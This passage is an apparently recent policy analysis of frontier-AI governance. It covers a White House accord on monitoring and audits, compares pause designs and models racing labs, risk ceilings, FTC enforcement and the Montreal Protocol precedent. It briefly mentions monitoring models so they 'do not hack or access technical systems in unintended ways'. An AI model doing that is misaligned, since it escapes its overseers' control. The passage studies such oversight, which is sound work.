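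The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the one-page text at length. Under the first of the accord's four layers, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The other three layers, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, are meant to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

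The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that the companies are committed to them either way.

The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor could therefore approve controls that another's would reject, and the accord doesn't require either to publish the results.

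| Design | What starts a pause | What it covers | Who must join first | Penalty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | The developer's own model nears a dangerous capability | That model's release, storage or further development | Nobody | Mostly criticism | Safeguards are ready |
| Coordinated pausing, by contract | Any participant's model fails a test | Similar models at every participant | The developers that sign | Contractual penalties | The participants or a shared auditor decide |
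| Coordinated pausing, by law | Any developer's model fails a test | Similar models at every developer | Nobody; the law covers them all | Fines | The regulator decides |
| Walkout pledge | Enough researchers at every lab sign | The signatories' work on capabilities | *N* people at each lab | None | *K* months pass |
| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation | All frontier labs, ideally | None proposed | Safety has overtaken capabilities |
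| White House Accord | No provision for a pause | Controls and audits | Nobody | None | No end date |

Gan applies the model of three racing labs to the accord and concludes that it would not slow them. Each lab would gain just as much from arriving first, and it would still be free to choose its own speed even if a law made all four layers compulsory. The audits could reduce the danger by making safety research more productive, but the labs would respond by racing harder. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

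This conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions that the labs choose their speed once and that the accord leaves their rewards unchanged. Gan acknowledges that the model can't measure how well the audits work. In practice, an alarming audit might delay a particular AI model, as an alarming test did when OpenAI slowed work on Astra, but the company would still decide whether to stop.

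Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* also supports the accord, arguing that companies can adapt their controls as models change and that outside auditors may find flaws before anyone gets hurt. After an accident, the audits would help courts distinguish recklessness from bad luck. Most importantly, because the promises are public, the FTC might be able to punish a company that breaks them.

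The FTC poses a real but modest threat. It can usually seek a fine only if a deceptive company violates an order the agency has already obtained against it. Its largest such fine was the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay in 2019. By the deterrence condition, a $5 billion fine with a 50% chance of detection deters only violations that would gain the company less than $2.5 billion. And the FTC could enforce only what the companies promised, so a developer that met all four requirements could train as fast as it was able to without breaking a promise.

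The Cato Institute also has doubts about the accord because it doesn't bind a new developer that never signed, specify who decides whether controls are "robust", or limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. Officials might sue or block a model through export controls, as they did with Claude Fable 5. That uncertainty could make companies more careful, but also reluctant to sign anything more specific.

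### Fixing the danger or the delay

A binding agreement would also have to specify what a developer owes if safety research goes badly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares two promises a regulator might make about a lab. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month, for example to about 1%. A development deadline sets the latest date by which the lab must reach each level of capability, so that a foreign rival can't overtake it. Whether the lab can keep both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

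In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if the lab had done no safety research. To reach the ceiling, the lab has to halve the danger almost six times. This takes 17.2 months if the lab spends all its compute on safety and the research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes. The lab has 30 months in total, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more. Since 17.2 is 57% of 30, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. At half the assumed productivity, the safety work alone would take more than 34 months.

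That minimum leaves no compute for development. Gan shows that a lab can keep both promises if safety research is about 21% more productive than the minimum. The lab first uses all its compute for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. But customers get nothing for two years and lose 13% of the value of five years of service, which few developers would accept. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start and reduces the value of their service by 4.1%.

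A regulator that can't rule out unproductive safety research therefore has to choose whether to guarantee a limit on the danger or on the delay. A ceiling fixes the danger, but the delay could last for years. Rules that divide up a lab's compute fix the delay instead and let the danger vary. One example, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, reserves at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

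Developers would probably prefer a rule about compute, since they could calculate its cost before signing. It would also be easier to enforce, because inspectors can measure, at least roughly, how a developer uses its chips. To enforce a ceiling, they would have to estimate the danger itself, which experts disagree about enormously. A developer accused of exceeding the ceiling could always find someone who thought it hadn't. A ceiling lowers *q* in the deterrence condition and makes false accusations more likely, so it needs a larger bond.

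### What made the Montreal Protocol work

Companies have accepted binding limits on a profitable product before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, and later amendments banned almost all use.

In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, made an if-then commitment. It promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the chemicals if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. DuPont judged the evidence itself. In early March 1988, when three senators asked it to keep the promise, its chairman replied that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a major scientific review found that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont announced that it would phase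 out CFCs. The announcement came 13 years after its promise, when governments had already agreed on binding cuts.

Those cuts were bearable partly because CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue and the company was developing substitutes. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so they would sell well only if a treaty restricted CFCs. AI developers have no comparable substitute for more capable models. They could sell more of their existing models, but by the earlier estimate this would recover only about $1 billion of the $16 billion that a joint pause would cost Anthropic.

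The protocol also took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so each country could sign without fear of bearing the burden almost alone. A similar threshold would suit AI, but it would have to be higher than two thirds, because a single developer that kept racing might overtake everyone else. No Chinese developer has yet offered to stop. A country that kept making CFCs, by contrast, damaged the ozone layer in proportion to its output and couldn't use them to get ahead of the others.

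Finally, members of the protocol stopped importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. This made staying out costly, and a country could end the restriction by joining. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, but because it does so whether or not China agrees to limit AI, the controls give China no reason to accept a limit. Washington would have to offer to relax them for countries that joined a verified pause, and so give up part of the lead that the controls protect, to use them as the protocol used trade.
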